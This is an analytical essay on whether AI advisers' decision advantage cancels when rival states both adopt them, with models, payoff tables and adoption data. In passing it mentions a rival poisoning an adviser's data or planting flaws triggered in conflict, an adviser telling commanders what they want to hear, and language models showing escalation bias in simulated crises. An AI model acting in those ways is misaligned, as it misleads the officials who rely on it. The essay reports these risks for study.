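# Whether the decision advantage from AI advisers disappears when rival states both adopt them

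## What decision advantage means and how widely AI advisers are used

Governments have begun to give officials and military commanders AI advisers, which are systems that help them judge what a rival is doing, what it may do next and how to respond. An adviser supplies assessments, forecasts or options, and humans make the decision. It is usually built on a large language model, the text-producing technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The usual justification is that an adviser should give its owner an edge over rival states. Critics reply that the rival will soon have a similar adviser, and that the edge will then disappear while both states still carry the risks.

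Pentagon officials use "decision advantage" to mean the ability to make informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary", according to Military Times. A state can have speed or quality without the other. A staff might reach the right assessment after the rival has already moved, or a commander might act within minutes on a misread radar track. Speed is much easier to measure than quality, because nobody observes how the decision not taken would have turned out. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Department of the Navy has built its new AI strategy around "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response, which would improve if responses became faster, even if they also became worse.

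An AI adviser differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It also differs from a targeting tool, which finds, labels and ranks things to strike, though in practice one system can do both jobs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an analyst who uses a system as a targeting tool when picking a target from its ranked list, and then as an adviser when asking it for strike options and their likely civilian harm. Their category of "decision support" includes both uses, so their findings apply to AI advisers but not only to them. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that only recommend.

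### Relative gains and the Red Queen

A relative gain is an improvement that helps only to the extent that it exceeds the rival's. Someone who stands up at a concert sees better until the people in front stand up too, and then everyone has roughly the same view as before but has to stand. An absolute gain benefits its holder even if the rival improves equally. A warm coat, for example, keeps its owner warm however good the neighbour's coat is. Cancellation is the loss of a relative gain when the rival makes the same improvement.

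Rivals' advantages can cancel out once or repeatedly. Competition in which they cancel repeatedly, so that each side must keep improving just to hold its position, is called a Red Queen dynamic. The term comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who studied how long groups of organisms survive in the fossil record in his 1973 paper *A New Evolutionary Law*. He found that, within a given kind of organism, a group that had already lasted a long time was about as likely to die out in the next stretch of time as a young one, so long adaptation had apparently not made it safer. He explained this by arguing that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also adapting, so each one's improvement worsens conditions for the rest. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one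 must run hard just to stay in place.

The Red Queen analogy assumes that competition is zero-sum. Van Valen described species as dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the others' loss. Rival states in a crisis compete over some things but share an interest in others, above all in avoiding a war that neither side wants. How far the analogy applies to AI advisers therefore depends on how much of their benefit comes from having an advantage over the rival.

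### The argument against restriction and the reply

The case against restricting AI advisers rests on the decision advantage they offer. If an adviser lets a staff notice a mobilisation hours earlier, or compare ten responses in the time it used to take to draft one, then a state that limits such advice gives up those benefits while its rival keeps them. The rival has no reason to follow suit, and the loss would show in a crisis, when it would do the most harm. In September 2026, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". He was speaking of AI development as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to limits on use.

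The reply has four steps:

1. The gain is relative. In a contest between states, an AI adviser is worth having to the extent that its owner decides better or faster than the rival.
2. The rival adopts. Soon enough to matter, the rival gives its own officials advisers of similar quality.
3. The gain cancels. Both sides now decide better or faster than before, by about the same amount, and neither is ahead.
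4. The common costs stay. Harms that come with relying on AI advisers fall on both sides, and they do not shrink because the rival bears them too.

If all four hold, two states that have both adopted AI advisers are in the same relative position as before, but both now bear the drawbacks of using them. The decision advantage is then no longer a good reason to refuse a limit that binds both states.

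Common costs are the harms that remain for both sides after the relative gains have cancelled, chiefly shared errors and lost decision time. The worry about errors is mainly that they will be correlated, meaning that different systems tend to make them on the same cases and in the same direction. For instance, two advisers trained on much the same text might both misclassify a military exercise as preparation for an attack. Decision time is lost because, if each government believes that the other can decide in minutes, neither feels able to take a day. That could strengthen the first-move incentive, the benefit a state expects from acting before its rival in a crisis. It could also make inadvertent escalation more likely, where a state raises the level of conflict through deliberate acts whose effect on its rival it did not foresee.

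No single author seems to have combined the four steps for AI advisers. The Pentagon's definition of decision advantage already includes the comparison with a rival, and the idea that mutual improvement cancels out comes from Van Valen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways supply part of the fourth step. They argue that humans struggle to check such systems' recommendations under time pressure. They also list escalation among the possible failures, citing simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a marked bias towards it. But they write about risks to American operations and do not address what happens when both sides have the tools. They recommend testing, training and clearer accountability rather than a ban.

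Critics of the argument dispute different steps. Those who think a lead lasts reject the second or the third, because a rival may buy or copy a similar model and still fail to use it well. For example, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. Those who think better advice helps both sides reject the first step, at least as a general claim. If an adviser correctly tells each government that the other is not about to attack, both are better off, and neither side's gain cancels the other's. The fourth step is also open to doubt, since rival systems may fail in different ways and a government could spend the time it saves on deliberation.

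### Kinds of restriction

Even if every step is true, it does not follow that a state should hold back alone. A unilateral restriction is a limit that one state places on its own use of AI advisers, whatever its rival does. A reciprocal restriction is a limit that rival states accept together. Cancellation most directly supports reciprocal restriction, because if the advantage cancels when both sides have the tools, both could give them up and lose little. A state that restricts itself while its rival adopts avoids some of the drawbacks that both would share, but it may fall behind.

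Restrictions also differ in what they take away. A ban on AI advice removes the gains in both the quality and the speed of decisions. A limit on scope removes both in one field only, such as assessments of whether a nuclear attack is under way. A required delay, such as a fixed waiting period between a system's recommendation and the decision, gives up speed but keeps most of the gain in quality. A government that values better assessments but fears losing decision time could therefore choose a delay over a ban. The claim that restrictions sacrifice a state's advantage is much weaker for a delay that binds both sides than for a one-sided ban.

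Current American policy pushes the other way. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release, and they criticise the rule for leaving less time for evaluation. A supplier has set some limits on scope. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Neither term would have stopped Claude from advising a commander. Proposals to pause the development of advanced AI, like the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, concern which models exist rather than who may take advice from them.

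### How widely the United States uses AI advisers

The largest figures concern GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial language models that opened in December 2025. Before it, by officials' account, about 80,000 people in the department used such tools. The department announced one million unique users in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave Congress a figure of over 1.2 million in May. After that the officials stopped counting the same thing:

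- In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of one and a half million people using AI "every day", a remark that DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported simply as 1.5 million users.
- On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal at some point and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, as Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported.
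- On September 23, Stanley gave a weekly figure of up to 2 million, in MeriTalk's account. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, has it as more than 2 million.

These figures conflict. Two million people cannot have used the portal in one week if only 1.7 million have ever logged in, unless the officials were counting different populations. Daily use is also unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds over a summer of rapid expansion. Mazol appears to have been the most careful, since he separated people who had tried the portal from people who rely on it. Half a million regular users, out of a workforce of about three million, is probably the best estimate.

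Most of that use is not advice on national security. Michael's examples were a job description and an annual report to Congress that staff could draft in five hours instead of 200. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the quality of the work remained unproven. The user counts show how quickly a large military can give its staff language models, which bears on how fast a rival might do so, but they are not counts of AI advisers.

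The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon, comes closer to being an AI adviser. It merges satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, and lets commanders plan and order strikes from the same screen. According to Mazol's figures in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), its user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Much of Maven is a targeting tool that relies on image recognition, but its language model does something nearer to advising. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

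For most of this period that model was Claude, and its best-known use was in Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in early 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Accounts of what Claude contributed differ a good deal. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters in charge, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal list of uses that includes intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. A source familiar with the system told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still drove the targeting. Michael said in June that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can then help work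 out when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces.

Some of this rests on unnamed sources, and Pentagon officials have an interest in stressing human control. Still, it seems safe to accept at least the most modest version, in which a language model serves as an adviser by processing the intelligence or assessing the timing, and a human decides.

The benefits that officials claim for the campaign are nearly all about speed and volume. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also said in the same statement that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures the quality of the decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics have blamed overreliance on AI for strikes on civilian sites, while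 the White House maintained that every target was legitimate. The campaign shows what one side can do with these tools, but it doesn't test whether the advantage disappears when both sides have them, because Iran was a far weaker opponent.

### China, and advice to heads of government

Far less is public about China. According to The Decoder, researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of open procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese military, and found interest in AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, disinformation with faked video, and target acquisition on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests show what an organisation wants to buy or try out, not what its officers use every day, and most of these items are sensors, weapons or targeting tools. There appears to be no Chinese equivalent of the GenAI.mil counts. The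 second step of the argument, that the rival adopts, is therefore well supported for military AI in general but much less so for AI advisers.

All the use described so far is by staffs and operational commands. Presidents, prime ministers and party leaders make the gravest decisions in a crisis between nuclear powers, and there is even less evidence about their use of AI advisers. Stanley's statement to Congress describes Maven as a shared display for decision-makers from the deployed operator up to the President. That means the President can have access to the display, but it does not establish that he sees a language model's assessments or options, or that he has acted on any. Donald Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America reported, but that leaves open who or what would advise that person.

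Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in 2025 that he often turned to AI chatbots for a second opinion. This is the clearest such admission from a head of government, and it concerns ordinary politics. Indirect influence is probably more common, because many staff help draft a leader's briefing and any of them may have used a language model. The published user counts cannot show how often this happens.

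## The case that gains cancel and common costs remain

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that when rival states all improve their weapons, "no one gains much of an advantage, but all are left at greater risk". Their argument concerns weapons and automated warfare rather than advice, but the fictional war they use to illustrate it begins with AI advisers. Officials give AI systems intelligence about an opponent's forces and ask for the most promising plan. The systems make better decisions than humans, so the officials give them more influence. When a new weapon cuts the warning time before an attack, each military gives its systems some control over retaliation because it doesn't trust the other side to refrain from doing the same. One system then detects a nonexistent attack, and the war is over before anyone finds the fault.

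The advisers in this story give good advice, and each step makes sense for the state that takes it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which choices that are rational for each party are disastrous for the group. In their most extreme example, leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back may accept a 10% chance of human extinction instead.

The argument looks most convincing for speed. A fast decision is valuable in a crisis largely because it comes before the rival's. If both staffs cut a ten-hour assessment to one hour, neither gains a lead, and both have nine fewer hours in which to notice a mistake. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes a possible "arms race in speed" that brings no net relative advantage and may leave both sides worse off. He doesn't think there is an AI arms race in the usual sense of runaway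 spending, since by one estimate AI research took only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020, but he worries about the kind of war that competition could produce. He recalls Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, even if they were bad ones. A state might feel it had to match that speed even if its own decisions got worse.

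Poison gas is a historical parallel. Germany developed it in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon, and Scharre points out that gas added to the suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage.

Scharre is mainly concerned with machines that take over decisions in combat. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said he expected it to take decades before war moved faster than humans can think. Humans still make the decisions when they use AI advisers, so only the milder worry about having less time to decide applies directly.

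The argument also depends on the rival catching up quickly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an essay against relaxing AI safety rules for national advantage, Abiri (2025) argues that it will. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that military advantage is always relative, so when a technology improves gradually, other states can develop their own version and keep rough parity. Their main subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which they think could give one state a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap. Advisers that improve with each new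 language model seem closer to the gradual case. But the Stanford figures are from early 2025, and they compare models' test scores, not how well each country's officials use the models.

### A simple contest

A small model makes the argument more exact. Two states, A and B, are in a dispute that only one of them can win, for example over control of a strait. Let a and b stand for how effective each state is in the dispute. A prevails with probability

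a / (a + b)

and B prevails otherwise. Economists call a formula like this a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits this type to Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, the effort that people put into winning privileges such as monopolies. Now suppose that an AI adviser multiplies its owner's effectiveness by k.

If the two states are evenly matched, with a = b = 1, each has a 50% chance. If k is 1.5 and only A adopts an adviser, A's chance rises to 1.5/2.5, or 60%, and B's falls to 40%. If B then adopts an equally good one, A's chance is 1.5/3, and both are back at 50%.

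To add common costs to the model, let winning be worth 100, and let a disaster, such as a war that neither side wanted, cost each state 300. Suppose the probability of disaster is 1% if neither state has an adviser, 1.5% if one does and 3% if both do. A state's payoff is then 100 times its chance of winning, minus 300 times the chance of disaster. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. They only illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together.

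| Situation of the state | Chance of prevailing | Value of that chance | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state adopts | 50% | 50 | 1% | 3 | 47 |
| It adopts, the rival does not | 60% | 60 | 1.5% | 4.5 | 55.5 |
| It does not adopt, the rival does | 40% | 40 | 1.5% | 4.5 | 35.5 |
| Both states adopt | 50% | 50 | 3% | 9 | 41 |

Suppose B holds back. A gets 47 if it also holds back and 55.5 if it adopts, so it adopts. Now suppose B adopts. A gets 35.5 if it holds back and 41 if it adopts, so again it adopts. B faces the same choice, and both end up with 41 when they could have had 47. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. (Other numbers produce other games, including some in which each state would gladly hold back if it could be sure that the other would.)

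The value of k has no effect on the payoff when both adopt. If a better adviser tripled its owner's effectiveness, a sole adopter would prevail 75% of the time and get 70.5, while the state without one would get 20.5. If both adopted, each would still get 41. So a large edge over an opponent without advisers, such as the one American officials claim to have had in the campaign against Iran, shows only that a state does badly when its opponent has advisers and it doesn't.

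The result depends much more on the assumption about disasters. If advisers had no effect on the chance of disaster, both states would get 47 whether they adopted or not, and would lose only the money they spent. Advisers whose gains cancel are therefore pointless, but they are harmful only if they also impose common costs. If two advisers lowered the chance of disaster to, say, 0.5%, each state would get 48.5 and mutual adoption would be the better outcome. People who think better advice helps both sides are essentially assuming this. The jump from 1.5% to 3% when the second state adopts matters less. If the second adviser added only as much risk as the first, for a total of 2%, each state would get 44, still below 47.

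### When equal improvements do not cancel

In this model, the gains cancel even if one state is stronger than the other. If A is twice as effective as B, it prevails two-thirds of the time, both before and after advisers multiply each state's effectiveness by 1.5.

However, the gains cancel only if the multipliers are equal. If A's adviser multiplies its effectiveness by 1.5 and B's only by 1.2, A prevails about 55.6% of the time when both adopt. Its payoff is then 46.6, slightly less than the 47 it would get if neither did, so with these numbers even a lasting lead doesn't quite make up for the extra risk of disaster. A would need a multiplier about 27% larger than B's to come out ahead. B would be worse off than before in either case.

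The contest must also depend only on the ratio of the two sides' effectiveness, so that scaling both by the same factor changes nothing. Economists have several formulas without that property. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, sets out the assumptions that lead to the ratio form and those that lead to a rival form, in which the winning chances depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer had proposed the difference form for contests, including wars, where the losing side need not lose everything. In a simple version of it, A prevails with probability

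1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Two evenly matched states still cancel each other out, because the difference between them is zero before and after. Unequal states don't. With a = 2 and b = 1, A prevails about 73% of the time. If both adopt advisers with k = 1.5, their effectiveness becomes 3 and 1.5, the difference grows from 1 to 1.5, and A prevails about 82% of the time. With the same disaster costs as before, A's payoff goes up from 70.1 to 72.8 while B's falls from 23.9 to 9.2. The stronger state would then have a good reason to refuse a mutual limit, even though its rival had an equally good adviser.

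It is hard to say which formula suits a crisis between states. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, such as full information and a uniform battlefield. He expected the difference form to apply where information is poor, the loser has places of refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted. Information is poor in real crises, which somewhat favours the difference form. But he was thinking of military combat, and a diplomatic confrontation may not follow either formula closely. The result also depends on how an adviser helps. If it adds the same fixed amount to each side's effectiveness instead of multiplying it, the gains cancel exactly under the difference form and favour the weaker side under the ratio form.

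Fixed advantages cause a similar problem. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, works out which formulas can describe contests where some participants begin with a head start. As an illustration, suppose that two states each have an effectiveness of 1 and that geography adds 1 to the defender's total. If each state's chance of winning is its share of the combined total, the attacker wins one time in three. If both states multiply their effectiveness by 1.5 and the geography stays the same, the attacker's chance rises to 1.5/4, or 37.5%, because the defender's head start is now a smaller share of the total.

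### How equal growth can favour attack or defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine this kind of failure in most detail. They show that the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, can change as both sides spend more, although analysts often describe it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, for instance, the ratio is 3 to 1, but the attacker will often need more or less than $6 million to overcome a defence that cost $2 million.

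Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so a defender who builds the whole length gets far more than twice the protection. They apply the same reasoning to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed by invading through Belgium in 1940. France had left that part of its frontier uncovered, apparently in part because of the cost. They think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the war would have gone better for the defender.

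In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker must outnumber the defender at some point along the front to break through, traditionally by a rule of thumb of 3 to 1. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at one weakly held point, and more troops on both sides make the breakthrough bigger. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. As both armies grow, the defender eventually fills the whole front, and the attacker can no longer outnumber it by enough at any point. Equal growth therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

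The same pattern appears in their model of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching independently. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a system with ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 usable ones. If better tools multiply both sides' discoveries by 1.5, each finds three, and the attacker expects 2.1. But if the two sides start by finding six each, the attacker expects 2.4 at first and only 0.9 once both find nine. The improvement is the same 1.5 in both cases, and the balance shifts towards attack in one and towards defence in the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if automated tools made both sides find the same flaws more often, this would favour the defender, because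 a flaw that both have found is no longer of use to the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every contest to turn in the defender's favour eventually. If a ship has one interceptor for each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, five missiles get through in an attack of ten and seven or eight in an attack of fifteen. The larger attack is more dangerous although the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

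None of these models is about advice. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss AI only as a way for a military to deploy more drones or find more software flaws. The search for flaws is probably closest to what an AI adviser does. One state's staff may ask its adviser where the rival's forces are exposed, while the rival's staff asks its own adviser the same question about those forces. Equal adoption may still help one side more than the other, favoring the attacker if both advisers are only moderately thorough and the defender if both are very thorough.

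It does not follow that equal adoption must make war more or less likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to draw conclusions about stability, and they treat the advantage of striking first as separate from the ease of attack. States may not fare steadily better or worse as attack becomes easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, because they can then keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a great advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

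Exact cancellation is therefore a special case, but the argument still holds if most of the advantage disappears and what remains is smaller than the common costs. Nobody can infer cancellation just because both states have similar advisers. Equal adoption could also help or hurt a state that depends on defence, and a government would want to know which before it agreed to a limit.

### What follows for restraint

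If the premises hold, mutual restraint is better for both states than mutual adoption (47 versus 41 in the model). The argument doesn't show that either state should hold back alone.

Suppose both states have advisers and A gives its own up. The chance of disaster falls from 3% to 1.5%, which adds 4.5 to each state's payoff. But A's chance of prevailing drops from 50% to 40%, which takes 10 from its payoff and adds 10 to B's. A's payoff therefore falls from 41 to 35.5, while B's rises from 41 to 55.5. With these probabilities, giving up its adviser alone would benefit A only if a disaster lowered each state's payoff by more than about 667. In this model, the Pentagon's complaint about unilateral disarmament is a fair objection to a one-sided limit, but not to a reciprocal one.

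States would have to arrange such a limit themselves. Scharre compares the competition in speed with automated trading on financial markets, where very fast algorithms have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set time when prices move too quickly. Because the halt applies to everyone, no trader has to worry about stopping alone. States have no such regulator, and in the model each would gain 8.5 by breaking an agreement the other kept.

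In the model, both states also adopt at the same time, whereas in practice one usually gets there first. Scharre notes an argument by the political scientist Charles Glaser that competing is sometimes rational even when the rival will respond, and a temporary lead could be one reason. Abiri likewise concedes that giving up safety oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. While A is the only adopter, it gets 8.5 more than under mutual restraint, and once B has caught up, A gets 6 less. As a rough estimate, if similar disputes kept arising at a steady rate, A would have to stay ahead for about 41% of the period to break even. Over a decade, that is just over four years, so a lead of a few months wouldn't be nearly enough. If rivals can get similar AI models within months, a lead that long would have to come from how well a military uses them.

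## The case that a lead lasts and limits are costly

Those who expect a lasting edge doubt that a rival with a similar AI adviser will use it equally well. A staff with good data, years of practice and officers who know when to distrust the machine should keep making better decisions than a staff that has just installed the same software. If so, the two states' gains never fully cancel out, and a limit on AI advice harms the leading state more than it harms its rival.

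### What American officials claim

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, set out the official version of this argument in a memo to senior Pentagon leaders on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, claims that it already leads its adversaries in integrating AI, and lists the strengths that should keep it ahead: computing power, model innovation, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations that no other military can replicate. The data matter most here because the other strengths mainly produce commercial models, which rivals may be able to buy or copy.

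Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and much of his memo is about removing obstacles inside the Pentagon. He gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Officials who refuse a data request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Agent Network, one of the seven projects he chose to set the pace, develops AI agents to support decisions, from campaign planning to individual strikes, so at least part of it would be an AI adviser.

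He also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned adviser might, for instance, tell commanders what they want to hear. The memo gives no estimate of either risk, so this is a statement of priorities rather than a finding. Hegseth also doesn't consider what happens to the risks of imperfect alignment if the rival reasons in the same way.

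The Navy strategy that acting secretary Hung Cao signed in 2026 repeats that sentence almost word for word. Cao said the strategy would let the service "out-learn and out-fight any adversary", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Its main measure is Mean Time to Effect, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists the five stages it covers. Sensors collect the data, networks carry them to a processing hub, software marks their classification and controls who may see them, engineers and operators analyse them, and the fleet receives a new tactic or software update. The results feed back into the first stage. A day lost to a classification dispute counts as much as one lost to slow analysis, so a newer language model would speed up only part of the process.

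The Navy's planners argue that in a long war the force that learns faster will dominate. Suppose each learning cycle makes a force 1% more effective. After a year, a force that completes a cycle every week would be 68% more effective, while one that completes a cycle every month would be only 13% more effective. The gap would widen even if both used the same AI model. Real gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, and the slower side could copy whatever worked, so a lead wouldn't grow like this for long.

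It is less clear that the United States has the lead Hegseth claims. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has emphasised that the department historically under-deployed AI. In Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), Stuart Wagner, then the Navy's new data and AI chief, warned that the service was overwhelmed by data and couldn't turn it into new tactics fast enough for a modern war. Hegseth himself concedes that a data advantage is meaningless if the department's people can't exploit it. Mean Time to Effect tracks only the US Navy's pace, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for China's navy, so outsiders can't tell which learns faster.

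### Why tools spread faster than the skill to use them

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained this kind of gap in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain completed the first flat-decked carrier in 1918, but the United States and Japan did the most to rebuild their fleets around carriers. Few navies have followed, because carriers are expensive and require new training, planning and command.

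AI advisers cost far less than aircraft carriers, and a government can license an adviser in weeks. But to benefit fully, it may have to change who sees which data, who drafts the options and who is allowed to question them. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that advisers will spread quickly but governments will be slow to use them well. It doesn't imply that the current leader will stay ahead. The Pentagon is an old organisation with successful habits, and Horowitz argued that such organisations often cope worst with innovations that force them to reorganise.

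Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), offer an economic explanation. Machine learning makes prediction cheap. By prediction they mean using known information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a radar contact is a warship. When one input becomes cheap, the inputs used with it become more valuable. Prediction is used with data, which make it possible, and judgment, which determines what matters and how much. An adviser might estimate a 20% chance that a convoy is preparing an attack. Whether that justifies raising the alert level depends on how officials weigh the danger of surprise against the danger of provoking a war, and buying the model doesn't give them that judgment.

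But Goldfarb and Lindsay don't promise a lasting edge to whoever adopts first. They expect AI to make military organisations more complicated and enemies to attack the data and judgment that its predictions depend on. They are most doubtful about AI where data are scarce and goals are disputed. A crisis between nuclear powers fits that description well. Data from two decades of American operations, many of them against insurgents, may be excellent for training AI to find a mobile missile launcher, but they contain much less about how China's leaders would behave in a confrontation over Taiwan.

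How a staff divides its work also matters. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking between people and machines as well as speeding up existing procedures. The American staff system, which follows a Napoleonic model about 200 years old, may be a poor starting point. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the Pentagon must move to smaller, more adaptable staffs to keep its decision advantage over rivals such as China.

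Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, give the most detailed account of what such a lead would consist of. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), they say that militaries are racing to deploy AI when they should be racing for "analytic superiority", the advantage that comes from collecting data, building models from them and using those models in operations, while preventing an adversary from doing the same. This doesn't require the newest model, because a good enough model that a unit is already using beats a better one that is still in the laboratory.

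They explain why so many projects stall before that point. The data may be poor, or available when engineers build the model but not when a unit needs to run it. Sometimes nobody moves the model from the laboratory to the people who asked for it, or those people receive it without enough training. In most organisations, separate departments run the computers, build the models and use the models, and in a military these departments often work in isolation. A rival that copies the model still has to solve all of these problems.

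Google is their example of a lead that survived copying. In 2003 the company unveiled a system for storing and analysing data on a scale not possible before, then built faster search and other services on top of it. Competitors had nothing similar until an open-source version, Hadoop, appeared, and by then Google had moved on to the next generation. This resembles a Red Queen dynamic in which the leader keeps innovating and stays ahead.

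In one of Grossman and Goldman's examples, two opposing forces, Blue and Red, both have models that write intelligence assessments, much as an AI adviser would. Blue can pull ahead by adding a new type of data and working faster. Red can respond by corrupting the data Blue's model uses, or by planting flaws in Blue's systems and activating them when a conflict begins. A deeply integrated adviser may therefore give its owner a lead but also give the rival more to attack.

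Grossman and Goldman are much less confident than Hegseth that the lead will be American. They criticise him for focusing his memo on the latest models and not saying which analytic problems are worth solving, and they warn that an adversary may be more willing to change its priorities and better at spreading AI through its forces. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap is institutional, not technological. He thinks scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that produce more lethal forces than well-funded Western procurement does. These writers support the claim that adoption will be unequal, but leave open which side will benefit.

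### How quickly rivals get similar models

The model is the easiest part of an adviser to copy. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A rival state could install such a model on its own secret networks without asking an American company for anything.

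Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a similar trend between countries. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the answers of competing models, the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, slightly more than the 1.70% that Abiri quoted for February 2025. The gap is small, but if both editions of the index measured it the same way, it has stopped closing.

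Elbaum attributes much of this to distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by using the teacher's answers to a large number of questions as training material. This spares them much of the expensive work of learning from raw data. They need only the teacher's answers, not its parameters, so a company can keep its model secret and still lose much of its lead. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 teaching a model to follow instructions. That figure excludes the roughly $82,000 it had cost to train the starting model, so the example shows how cheap imitation can be once a developer has a model to build on.

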